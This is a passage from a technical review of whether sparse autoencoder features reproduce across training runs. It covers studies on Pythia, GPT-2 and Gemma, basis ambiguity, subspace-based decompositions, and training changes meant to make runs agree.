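In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (published 2026), Song and colleagues argue that researchers should treat agreement between training runs as an essential test of an SAE. If features change with every run, researchers must interpret each new dictionary from scratch, and others can't easily replicate a circuit built from its latents. Methods that steer a model or remove knowledge by changing a feature also assume that the feature is well defined.

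Song and colleagues also suggest choosing a $k$ for TopK SAEs at which training runs agree well. Reconstruction error alone gives no stopping point, because it keeps falling as $k$ grows.

They grant that perfect agreement on every feature is hard to reach. They answer the pragmatic view by arguing that a useful decomposition is more useful if its parts are stable. That may be true even if the network has many good decompositions rather than a single correct one.

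To show that high agreement is possible, they trained seven types of SAE on the layer-8 activations of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents and 500 million tokens. They repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents. Their score is again the average cosine after one-to-one matching. These are the results for five of the types:

| Type of SAE | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
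| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard (ReLU with an L1 penalty) | 0.47 | 0.57 |

L1 is the usual penalty on how strongly latents activate. A gated SAE applies a similar penalty only to the part that decides which latents are active. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

Matched latents with high cosines had similar meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of matched latents' explanations from 1 to 10. Samples of pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while samples from lower ranges averaged between 1.7 and 4.1. Lim and colleagues found that the two latents in a stable match usually fire on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90.

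Although the average cosine similarity in Song and colleagues' Pythia comparison was about 0.80, 2,743 pairs (17%) were below 0.58, so thousands of latents had no close counterpart.

As in the synthetic data, more frequent latents had higher similarity. In the Pythia TopK SAEs, the average was 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most frequent. But these two groups contain only 160 latents, about 1% of the total. The rest fall into three groups with averages between 0.74 and 0.89, and similarity varies widely within each.

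Frequency is a poor guide to whether a latent will reappear. When Lim and colleagues ranked latents by frequency, a stable latent ranked above an unstable one 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking them by how close their decoder vectors were to their ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary raised this to 82%. Latents in crowded regions were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite.

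### Why 0.80 and 42% are not directly comparable

Song and colleagues' 0.80 is an average cosine similarity, while Paulo and Belrose's 42% is the share of latents that pass a test. The same pair of dictionaries could produce both numbers, so the first does not indicate almost twice as much agreement as the second.

Suppose 42% of matched pairs have a cosine of 0.95 and the other 58% have a cosine of 0.69. The average is 0.80, yet only 42% pass a threshold of 0.7. More generally, if a share $s$ of pairs reaches 0.7 and no cosine is negative, the average must satisfy

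$$0.7s \;\le\; \text{average} \;\le\; s + 0.7(1-s)$$

If 42% of latents are stable, the average best match across all latents could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.83, while an average of 0.80 is compatible with a stable share of anywhere from a third to 100%. Lim and colleagues measured both in SAEs with 12,288 latents trained on Pythia-160M and found an average best match of 0.80, with 67% of latents stable.

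Paulo and Belrose's rule is also stricter because it includes the encoder vectors. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* shows how much this can matter. For one set of SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits, the average best match was 0.48, and 48% of latents had a match above 0.7, but only 1.7% passed a test like Paulo and Belrose's.

The choice of measure doesn't explain the whole difference, though. Song and colleagues' Pythia runs, with an average similarity of 0.82, probably did agree more than Paulo and Belrose's. In Paulo and Belrose's runs, latents with the same partner in both matchings averaged 0.72 and the rest averaged 0.33, so the overall average must be below 0.72.

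Dictionary size may be one reason Song and colleagues found higher agreement, since they used half as many latents on Pythia and smaller dictionaries tend to agree better. They also studied a different part of the model. Their shorter training should have lowered agreement, which usually rises with training.

For each type, they also chose the settings that gave the highest agreement between runs, so 0.82 is the best result from several attempts. On Pythia they chose a $k$ of 20, the smallest value they tried, which calls for some caution because too small a $k$ did the most damage in their synthetic experiments. They warn that runs with high agreement but poor reconstruction may have found the same incomplete set of features.

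Other training details can matter even more. Lim and colleagues got an average best match of 0.79 on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. For the same layer, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports 0.32 or less for ordinary TopK SAEs, which had twice as many latents.

### TopK against L1 training

The studies also disagree about which type of SAE is more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that, on GPT-2, standard and gated SAEs, both trained with an L1 penalty, agreed more between runs than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. They suggest that TopK's abrupt switching of latents on and off may make good solutions harder to find. Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs were more consistent than standard ones, and argue that TopK training encourages the conditions their uniqueness theorem requires.

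Gerasimov and colleagues got results on GPT-2 that support Paulo and Belrose. They called a latent stable if it had a match of at least 0.7 in 95% or more of the other runs. In a standard SAE with about 62 active latents, 81% of latents were stable, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE with 64. The standard SAE's poorer fit might have contributed to this gap, since it explained 83% of the variance in the activations and the TopK SAE explained 89%, but a gap remained when the two fitted about equally well. A standard SAE with 91 active latents explained 85.6% of the variance and had 76% stable latents, while a TopK SAE with 32 explained 86.2% and had 62%.

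The threshold is unlikely to explain the dispute, because Gerasimov and colleagues varied it and the standard SAE stayed ahead. Dictionary size doesn't explain it either, because their dictionaries were as large as Song and colleagues' on Pythia.

Latents that rarely or never fire are a more likely cause of the difference. Song and colleagues' standard SAEs had many of them, and their average includes every latent. If these latents score about 0.1 and the others match the TopK score of 0.82, the standard SAE's average would fall to 0.47 with about half its latents inactive. Gerasimov and colleagues used an extra loss term to revive inactive latents, so their standard SAEs may have had far fewer.

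The choice of settings could also favour TopK. On Pythia, the standard SAE did best with the strongest penalty that Song and colleagues tried, so an even stronger one might have done better. But on Gemma, the best penalty was in the middle of the range, and TopK still led by 0.79 to 0.57. Song and colleagues also compared each type of SAE at its own best setting, while the GPT-2 studies compared them at similar sparsity.

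Gated SAEs also use an L1 penalty, yet they scored 0.74 on Pythia, much closer to TopK than to the standard SAE. This makes it doubtful that L1 training itself is the problem.

The language model may also matter. The comparisons that favour L1 training used GPT-2, and those that favour TopK used Pythia and Gemma. JumpReLU's score rose from 0.49 on Pythia to 0.74 on Gemma, so the ranking can change between models. Training both types with both recipes on one model, and scoring only the latents that fire, would separate these explanations.

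## Ninety-six autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2

Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on Pythia shared fewer than half of their latents. When a latent in one SAE has no match in the other, the other SAE may have nothing for that part of activation space, or it may cover the same part with different vectors. Gerasimov and colleagues trained enough SAEs on one network to try to distinguish these cases.

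### How often each latent reappears

They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. All 96 used the same billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. Gerasimov and colleagues then took one SAE as the anchor and estimated a reappearance probability for each of its latents:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_j \cos\left(e_i, e_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right]$$

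Here $e_i$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$, $e_j^{(k)}$ is the decoder vector of latent $j$ in run $k$, and $N$ is 95. The bracket equals 1 if run $k$ has a latent whose cosine similarity with latent $i$ is at least 0.7, and 0 otherwise. For a latent that reappears half the time, the estimate is typically off by about five percentage points with 95 comparisons, and would be off by about 18 with eight.

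A latent is stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs (91 of 95) and unstable if it reappears in at most 5% (four of 95). About 10% of the latents were unstable and 52% were stable. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, so the remaining 38% must reappear in roughly 60% of runs on average. Most of the analysis compares only the stable and unstable latents.

The unstable share varies by layer and model. With dictionaries of the same size, it was 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2 and 3% at layer 10. It never exceeded about 4% in Gemma-2-2B, but was 47% in one of the larger SAEs on Pythia-160M.

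Even at the 10-billion-token plateau, about 8% of latents were still unstable. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in small training runs, reconstruction can look converged while decoder vectors from different seeds are hardly more similar than random ones.

### What the unstable latents do

| | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|
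| Share of the dictionary | 52% | 10% |
| Average share of tokens on which a latent fires | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Explanations that contain "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Explanations that contain "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |

These frequencies imply that of the 64 latents active on a typical token, about 38 are stable and only three are unstable.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the latents matter by removing randomly chosen stable latents from the SAE's reconstruction and, in a separate test, removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents fire a little less than half as often as stable ones, so the second test removed more activations. It still changed the explained variance only slightly, while removing the stable latents lowered it much more. They saw the same pattern when they fed the reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token.

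This result suggests that some of the disagreement arises because training only weakly constrains the vectors of latents that have little effect on the loss.

Most unstable latents respond to the spelling of words. A language model described one as responding to "Tor" at the start of words and another as responding to words ending in "-el". Stable latents more often respond to the function of words, for example to phrases that express purpose, such as "so as to". After seeing 100 labelled examples, GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable latents with 88% accuracy from such descriptions alone.

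The change between the two kinds is also abrupt. Even among latents that reappear in 5% to 10% of runs, 20.5% of explanations contain "phrase", about five times the share among the unstable ones. The unstable latents may therefore be a distinct group rather than one end of a continuous range.

### Two triangles in a plane

Two runs can learn entirely different decoder vectors and still describe the same activations equally well. Suppose part of a layer's activity lies in a plane and points in every direction equally often. Run A has three latents for this plane, with decoder vectors of length 1 at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Run B also has three, with decoder vectors of length 1 at 60, 180 and 300 degrees.

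Run A can rebuild any point in the plane exactly with at most two latents, neither negative, because every point lies between two neighbouring vectors of run A or along one of them. The same is true of run B. For example, to rebuild the point at 30 degrees and distance 1 from the origin, run A uses 1.155 of its vector at 0 degrees and 0.577 of its vector at 120 degrees, while run B uses 1.155 of its vector at 60 degrees and 0.577 of its vector at 300 degrees. Both runs use two active latents with the same total strength.

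Every vector in run A is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbour in run B, so the best cosine is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7, the two runs share no latents. But if a researcher compared the planes that the vectors span, the runs would match perfectly.

A real SAE could only approximate these reconstructions, because the correct strength of a latent follows a different linear rule on each side of its vector, and a simple encoder can apply only one. But the errors would be the same for both runs, since run B is run A rotated by 60 degrees.

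This kind of freedom is called basis ambiguity, because different sets of vectors can describe the same space. It lowers agreement more in spaces with more dimensions. A cosine of at least 0.7 means an angle of at most about 46 degrees. A random direction in a plane has a 25% chance of falling within that angle of a given vector, but in ten dimensions the chance is less than 1%.

### The shared space in GPT-2

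Gerasimov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the decoder vectors of the 96 SAEs. They measured how many dimensions a set of vectors occupies by its effective rank. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the singular values of the matrix of vectors, which measure how far the set extends in each of its main directions, then

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_k q_k \log q_k\right), \qquad q_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

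A set that extends equally in 100 directions has an effective rank of 100, and directions in which it barely extends add little to the rank. In samples of equal size, the unstable latents had an effective rank of about 450 to 500 out of 768, depending on how strictly Gerasimov and colleagues defined unstable. The stable latents had an effective rank of about 620.

Unstable latents from different runs also occupy a similar space, even though the individual vectors differ. The main directions of one run's unstable latents accounted for nearly as much of another run's unstable latents as the second run's own main directions did. A linear classifier could identify unstable latents from their decoder vectors with an F1 score of up to about 0.73, and it worked almost as well on a run it was not trained on.

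This is weaker evidence than the triangles might suggest, because a 500-dimensional space spans most of the layer's dimensions. Even a randomly chosen one would contain 65% of a typical vector's squared length. The classifier is better evidence of a specific shared region, because it has to separate unstable latents from all the others.

Two dictionaries that span the same space also aren't necessarily equally good. In the plane, two latents from either triangle are enough to rebuild any point. In 500 dimensions, an activation that needs one latent in run A might need hundreds in run B. The runs are equally good only if run B's latents also rebuild the activations sparsely. The ambiguity may instead come from many small spaces within the large one, each with its own interchangeable sets of vectors. The effective rank wouldn't distinguish this from ambiguity across the whole space.

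### A planted plane

To check that basis ambiguity can produce unstable latents, Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features.

TopK SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly, and the matching latents reappeared in nearly every run. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the planted features poorly. Even so, these latents spanned much more similar spaces across runs than expected by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that an SAE can recover a shared subspace without recovering the features in it.

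The runs probably recovered the plane imperfectly, because basis ambiguity alone would give a match rate above 25%. If each run had just three evenly spaced latents in the plane, a latent there would have a match at the 0.7 threshold about 76% of the time. Either the runs had very few latents in the plane, or many of the latents mixed directions in the plane with directions outside it.

The data also contained information about the planted features that the SAEs didn't use. Gerasimov and colleagues selected data points on which exactly one unstable latent was active and subtracted what all the other latents contributed. They then grouped the remainders into 20 clusters, whose centres were much closer to the planted features than the SAE's own vectors were. This procedure requires knowing the number of hidden features in advance, so it wouldn't work directly on a language model.

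When they put the cluster centres into the dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction did not improve, so the SAE's loss gave no reason to prefer the more accurate dictionary. Unlike in the triangle example, where neither answer is more correct, the data here had one true list of features. The runs disagreed because minimizing the loss couldn't identify that list.

### Whether the ambiguity comes from the network

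Results for other types of SAE suggest that something similar may happen in GPT-2. Standard SAEs had almost no unstable latents. In a standard SAE with an average of 91 active latents, 0.6% of latents were unstable, compared with 5.3% in a TopK SAE that explained about the same share of the variance.

The triangles show how the standard SAEs' penalty on strength could make this difference. Suppose the activity in the plane lies only along 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Run A rebuilds each point of length 1 with a single latent at strength 1, while run B needs two latents at strength 1 each, so a penalty on strength favours run A. A TopK SAE that can spend two latents on each point would score both equally, because it limits the number of active latents and not their strength.

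If GPT-2's activations were spread evenly over the shared region, standard SAEs could have learned different vectors in different runs, as TopK SAEs did. Their agreement suggests that the activations have preferred directions, which TopK training can miss. Another possibility is that standard SAEs devote fewer latents to this region. A penalty on strength can also lead every run to the same wrong description, as in Dorrell's example of dogs and labradors.

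Gerasimov and colleagues show with synthetic data that basis ambiguity is enough to produce unstable latents within a reproducible subspace, but they caution that this doesn't establish that every unstable latent in a real language model arises this way. Which latents count as stable or unstable also depends on the chosen thresholds, although the main trends held when the thresholds changed.

### A network with random weights

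In SAEs trained on the untrained GPT-2 mentioned earlier, whose weights are random, the share of stable latents collapsed over a wide range of matching thresholds. The statistics of text and the network's architecture are therefore not enough to produce the stability seen in the trained network.

Automatic explanations did not reliably reveal the difference, and Heap et al. found the same problem in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on versions with random weights. A language model explained 100 latents from each SAE, then judged whether the tokens highlighted in a text activated each latent.

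In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The two versions differed more in small models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector.

Heap et al. suggest that text may already have the sparse structure that SAEs look for, and that a random network may preserve or even amplify it. Latents from random networks tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while latents from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. An explanation such as "the word 'lock'" can therefore be accurate for a latent from either kind of network.

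The version of the paper listed by the machine learning conference ICML proposes stability as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check". Stability separated a trained network from a random, untrained one, which supports its use as a null check. It is less convincing as a filter for individual latents. If unstable latents are different vectors describing a real shared space, filtering them out also removes part of what the network represents. A stable latent could also reflect a regularity in the activations that the network never uses.

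### Pooling latents from several runs

Combining many runs can produce a more reproducible dictionary than a single run. Gerasimov and colleagues merged the latents of several SAEs and dropped near-duplicates. They then initialized a new SAE from the 16,384 latents with the highest reappearance probabilities and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

The new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable latents, and combining a modest number of runs was enough to achieve this. On SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, the average explanation score rose from 0.818 to 0.850. Scores on two tests of removing or isolating a concept fell slightly, from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090. An SAE that started from the least reproducible latents did worse than one that started from random vectors.

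So a dictionary can reconstruct almost as well without the latents that appear in only a few runs. But the brief training also lowered some latents' reappearance probabilities. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that the less reproducible directions help with reconstruction and are not just noise. They also note that the pooled SAE needs several complete training runs, so it isn't evidence that a single run could be equally stable without any tradeoff.

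### Concepts that lie on curves

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, propose a reason why a network may use a whole subspace for one concept. Many concepts, they suggest, vary continuously and lie on curved shapes called manifolds. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the days of the week form a circle and that years form a helix. When they gradually moved an activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed smoothly, which is evidence that the shape matters to the model's behaviour.

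A circle needs two dimensions, so no single latent can represent it. Bhalla and colleagues describe two ways an SAE can represent a circle with several latents. In subspace capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the circle's plane, and together they reconstruct every point. In tiling, different latents cover different stretches of the circle. If the circle represents the days of the week, one latent might respond to Monday and Tuesday and another to Wednesday. Both methods can reconstruct the circle well, and each has many versions, because the vectors can rotate within the plane and the tiles can start anywhere. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that runs with different seeds may give "different but equally valid decompositions".

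The SAEs trained on Llama spread each shape over many partly redundant latents, more than its dimensions required. To represent calendar years, most SAEs learned some latents that fired once every ten years, depending on the year's last digit, and others that carried information about the decade.

They also compared five types of SAE. The decoder vectors matched poorly across types, but on activations from a particular manifold, the latents gave very similar pictures of its shape. That fits the idea that the shape is real and the latents are one of many ways to cover it.

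However, this comparison involved different types of SAE rather than repeated runs of one type, so it supports the claim about seeds only indirectly. Some of the agreement also follows from good reconstruction because, as Bhalla and colleagues point out, an SAE that reconstructs the activations accurately must preserve their geometry, whatever its latents are.

### Subspaces as the parts

If this account is right, researchers who match latents one by one are comparing the wrong objects. The unique part of a network's representation might be a subspace, and the individual latents might be only one possible set of axes for it.

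Several newer methods build this idea into the decomposition. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups decoder vectors into blocks and limits the number of active blocks rather than active vectors. The method selects a block only by the length of its contribution. Rotating the axes inside a block doesn't change that length, so two runs that differ only by such a rotation count as the same decomposition.

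Their clearest example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which earlier researchers had found a family of neurons that detect curves at different angles. Ordinary SAEs had split the same family into more latents, each for a narrow range of angles. A single block covered all the angles and arranged them in a closed loop. Fel and colleagues argue that the large number of latents came from the SAE, not the network.

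*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves a uniqueness result for a similar method. The proof assumes a single feature with two or more dimensions, whose values are spread evenly over a sphere. If the groups are large enough and the penalty on their size is not too strong, every best solution uses one group for essentially all inputs, and that group spans exactly the feature's subspace.

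They also show why a standard SAE has no such natural stopping point. Even when two perpendicular vectors can rebuild every point in a plane, adding a third vector between them lowers the penalty on strength, for the same reason that the separate labrador latent does in Dorrell's example. Training a standard SAE with room for more latents therefore favors cutting one feature into narrower pieces, and the pieces could begin anywhere.

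The uniqueness result doesn't yet cover activations that combine several features, because Dalili and Mahdavi haven't proved that the encoder would select the right groups for them. Their experiments also don't show that groups always correspond to single concepts. One six-dimensional group in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own part of the space. In Mistral-7B, another language model, eight groups responded to the names of months, and two of them accounted for 67% of the activity. Two runs could therefore find the same space for all the calendar words but differ in whether they represent it as one feature or four.

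## Methods designed to make runs agree

Researchers have changed SAE training in several ways to make runs with different seeds return the same dictionary. When such a change works, it may have helped the runs find structure that the network has, or it may have picked one of many equally good descriptions, and agreement scores alone can't distinguish the two cases.

A shared setting sometimes makes runs agree even though nobody chose it for that purpose. For example, all the Gemma Scope SAEs share a seed. Paulo and Belrose warned that this could affect a study by Balagansky and colleagues, who matched features across adjacent layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Adjacent layers share much of their content, so some of the matches may be real, but the shared seed makes it hard to know how many.

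### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Nelson and colleagues asked what conditions would give an SAE only one solution, then changed the SAE's design to come closer to meeting those conditions. They want runs to agree on the codes as well as the dictionary, because an input's code determines which SAE features are active on that input.

Their first theorem, mentioned earlier, is that agreeing on the dictionary doesn't always determine the codes. The proof constructs a dictionary from $k$ vectors at right angles, where $k$ is the number of active latents. It then adds two more vectors in the plane of the last two. Either pair can produce any point in that plane, so for every encoder whose reconstructions use the plane, there is another that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. The earlier example with vectors at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees uses this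 construction.

The constructed dictionary is extreme because all its vectors lie in only $k$ dimensions. With 40 active latents, that would be 40 of the 768 dimensions in a layer of Pythia-160M. The theorem therefore proves that the ambiguity is possible but not that trained SAEs have much of it.

### Conditions for a nearly unique solution

To exclude such cases, Nelson and colleagues borrow the restricted isometry property from signal processing. It requires

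$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse code $z$, where $D$ is the dictionary and $\delta$ is less than 1. In other words, a reconstruction must have roughly the same length as its code. Like the spark condition, this prevents two sparse codes from giving exactly the same reconstruction. It also keeps very different codes from giving nearly the same one, which matters when reconstruction is imperfect.

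The difference between two codes with 40 active latents can involve 80 latents. A dictionary of 4,096 latents has more than $10^{169}$ sets of that size, far too many to check. Nelson and colleagues therefore require the property only for sets of latents that are active on some pair of actual inputs, and call this the approximate restricted isometry property. For decoder vectors of length 1, their measure of how far a set $S$ departs from it equals

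$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\neq j}(d_i\cdot d_j)^2$$

This is zero if the vectors are all at right angles. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, it averages about 0.10.

Their second theorem concerns two SAEs that both have this property and reconstruct every input with a small error. If the inputs are varied enough, the two dictionaries must be nearly the same, apart from order and sign, and so must the codes. The remaining differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. "Varied enough" means that for each latent, there are two inputs that have only that active latent in common, and that the strengths of latents that are active together vary in all $k$ dimensions.

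The proof resembles Hillar and Sommer's argument about planes. Inputs with the same active latents lie near one flat patch. The second SAE reconstructs these inputs well, so it must also have a patch nearby. Two patches that share one latent meet along that latent's direction, and the corresponding patches in the second SAE must meet along nearly the same direction.

Nelson and colleagues later formalised their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This exposed a gap in the original theorem, which assumed that each set of active latents came with one varied batch of inputs. The proof also requires the second SAE to use a single set of latents on the whole batch. The revised theorem assumes that the active latents' strengths fill a region with positive volume, so at least one part of the inputs is still varied enough for the proof,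 however the second SAE divides them.

Real features may not satisfy these conditions. If "labrador" is active only when "dog" is, two inputs can never share "labrador" alone. The theorem also holds only if errors are tiny. For 40 active latents and inputs of length 1, every error must be shorter than 0.007, even with an ideal dictionary. Nelson and colleagues' best reconstruction on Pythia had a mean squared error of 0.148, or a typical error of about 0.38. So although the theorem gives conditions that would make SAEs agree, it doesn't predict how much these SAEs should agree.

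### Three changes to the autoencoder

The identifiable SAE (iSAE) differs from a TopK SAE in up to three ways. First, its latents can be negative, and the iSAE keeps the $k$ largest in absolute value. This removes the need for pairs of latents with opposite decoder vectors, which take up space in the dictionary and violate the isometry property.

Second, training adds a penalty based on $R(S)$. For each input, the penalty covers the $2k$ latents that respond most strongly before the SAE discards all but $k$.

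The third change is a multi-step encoder:

$$z^{(t)} = \mathrm{AbsTopK}_k\!\left(S z^{(t-1)} + W(x-b)\right), \qquad z^{(0)}=0$$

Here $S$ is a learned matrix and AbsTopK is the signed selection rule. An ordinary encoder estimates each latent's strength from the input only once, so other active latents with overlapping vectors distort the estimate. With $S$, each of the five steps can correct for the latents chosen in the step before.

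Nelson and colleagues added these changes one at a time. Their synthetic data had 4,096 independent random directions in 768 dimensions, and their SAEs for Pythia-160M also had 4,096 latents. In the table, code overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| SAE | Dictionary similarity, synthetic | Code overlap, synthetic | Dictionary similarity, Pythia | Code overlap, Pythia | Squared error, Pythia |
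|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| With signed activations | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| With the penalty too | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| With the multi-step encoder too | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

On the synthetic data, the full set of changes makes runs agree almost perfectly. Most of the gain in dictionary similarity comes from signed activations, because they match how the data were made. The planted strengths were negative half the time, so a TopK SAE would have needed 8,192 latents to represent both signs of every feature.

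The synthetic results also show that runs can learn similar dictionaries but produce different codes. With signed activations, the dictionaries were very similar, but the code overlap was only 0.49. When Nelson and colleagues kept the same dictionaries but replaced the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard algorithm that selects latents one at a time for each input, the overlap rose to 0.91. So the dictionaries nearly determined the codes, but the ordinary encoder failed to find them.

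On Pythia, signed activations improved agreement between runs, but the other changes didn't. The penalty made the dictionary better conditioned, lowering $R(S)$ from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the level of random directions, but agreement fell slightly. With the multi-step encoder, agreement fell below that of the plain TopK SAE, even though this version reconstructed best. The same encoder also gave the best reconstruction and the lowest agreement on DINOv2, an image model from Meta.

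### Whether optimisation is the obstacle

Nelson and colleagues conclude that optimisation is the main remaining barrier to agreement between runs of the multi-step version. They reason that its encoder is expressive enough to reconstruct well, so training must be failing to bring the runs to the same solution. They acknowledge that the dictionaries may also be too small for the data.

Another explanation is that real activations don't meet the theorem's assumptions. If some concepts lie on curved shapes, as Bhalla and colleagues found for days and years, an SAE has to cover each curve with flat patches, and many arrangements of patches work equally well. A more flexible encoder might then reduce the error in a different way on each run. The synthetic results partly support this explanation, because the same encoder and training recipe reached near-perfect agreement when the data had a sparse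 source. But real activations may also be harder to optimise on.

Some evidence also supports the optimisation account. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) removes the learned encoder and solves directly for the best code for each input, using a penalty on strength. It then refits the strengths without that penalty and updates the dictionary. In four vision and language settings, agreement between runs was 17.6% higher for dictionaries and 35.9% higher for codes than the average of six types of SAE. Better codes can therefore make runs more alike on real activations. However, the method also penalises similar vectors that are active together, so part of the gain may come from this penalty rather than from better optimisation.

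Choi and colleagues also tested how well agreement between runs tracks recovery of the true dictionary. They compared seven methods on 16 kinds of synthetic data, which varied in the number of features and the imbalance between common and rare ones. The correlation was 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes. All 16 kinds of data were sparse sums of fixed directions, so the result supports using agreement as a stand-in for recovery only where the data have that structure. Whether this holds for a language model is part of the dispute.

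### Dictionaries made from real activations

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, used a constraint of another kind. They require every decoder vector to lie in the convex hull of the data, meaning that it must be a weighted average of real activations. Averaging over millions of activations would be too expensive, so they first group the activations into 32,000 clusters and use the cluster centres $C$. In the relaxed version, the dictionary is

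$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

Each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, and $\Lambda$ is a small correction of limited size.

On DINOv2, agreement between runs rose from 0.542 for a TopK SAE to 0.927 for the relaxed archetypal SAE. The two SAEs reconstructed the data about equally well, explaining 89.5% and 89.3% of the variance. Two older factorisation methods had about the same agreement between runs as the archetypal SAE but explained only 67% and 55% of the variance.

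In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) traced this agreement to initialisation. The cluster centres are the same in every run, and $W$ starts as an identity matrix, so two archetypal SAEs have identical dictionaries before training begins. They distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end of training, from stabilisation, where runs that start with different dictionaries converge.

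When archetypal SAEs were trained on Pythia-160M from different random starts, the average best match between runs was about 0.65 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.83 for ordinary TopK SAEs. In this setting, runs converged more slowly with the archetypal constraint than without it. When the archetypal SAEs kept their usual fixed start, their dictionaries stayed almost identical across runs throughout training.

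Brzozowski and Chung also found a problem with the score. Activations often share an offset from zero, and averaging keeps it, so unrelated averages point in similar directions. The cosine between different cluster centres averaged 0.36 on Pythia and 0.30 on DINOv2, but both figures fell to about zero after they subtracted the mean activation. Fel and colleagues say they standardised their activations, which would have removed the offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

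Fel and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on agreement between runs. They made collages of four objects, passed them through a vision model and trained SAEs with one latent for each kind of object. They then measured how accurately the best single latent showed whether an object was present. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE scored 94% and the TopK SAE 81%. The improvement is substantial, because always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the number of kinds of object. Archetypal dictionaries also usually matched the directions that image classifiers use to tell classes apart more closely.

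So the constraint may help SAEs find real concepts even if it doesn't make runs converge. Training a TopK SAE from the same cluster centres would show whether the gain comes from the constraint or from the initialization.

### Latents in a fixed order

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, put the latents in order of importance. Their ordered SAE has to reconstruct each input from the first latent alone, from the first two, and so on:

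$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\,\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i\le \ell} z_i d_i\Big\rVert^2$$

The weights $p(\ell)$ determine how much each cut-off counts. An early latent contributes to more of these reconstructions than a late one, so training favours putting the most useful features first. Wang and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions this loss recovers the true features in order of frequency. But the proof assumes the spark condition and a dictionary that is already unique up to order and scale, so the theorem adds only the order, which standard agreement scores ignore.

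In practice, the rule can also change which vectors an SAE learns. Wang and colleagues planted 100 features in 80 dimensions, some much more common than others. Compared with an ordinary SAE, an ordered one raised recovery of the true features from 0.48 to 0.81, but raised agreement between runs only from 0.57 to 0.66.

If two vectors each have a cosine of 0.81 with the same true feature and their errors are unrelated, their cosine with each other is about 0.81², or 0.66. This matches the agreement between the ordered SAEs. The ordinary SAEs resembled each other more than they resembled the truth, which suggests that they shared some errors. Ordering increased agreement only slightly, so agreement alone understates how much closer it brought the SAEs to the true features.

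The synthetic data had a strong order for the method to find. On Gemma-2-2B, Ordered SAEs agreed better across runs than Matryoshka SAEs over roughly the first thousand latents, but less well over the full dictionary of 4,096. Matryoshka SAEs apply a similar rule to a few nested groups of latents.

Shared starting weights had a large effect here too. Wang and colleagues trained pairs of ordered SAEs on Pythia-70M, with each SAE in a pair trained on a different text dataset. Pairs that started from the same seed reached an agreement of 0.8 over the full dictionary and had almost identical order, well above the results for different seeds. The researchers suspect training hardly moves the late latents from their initial values.

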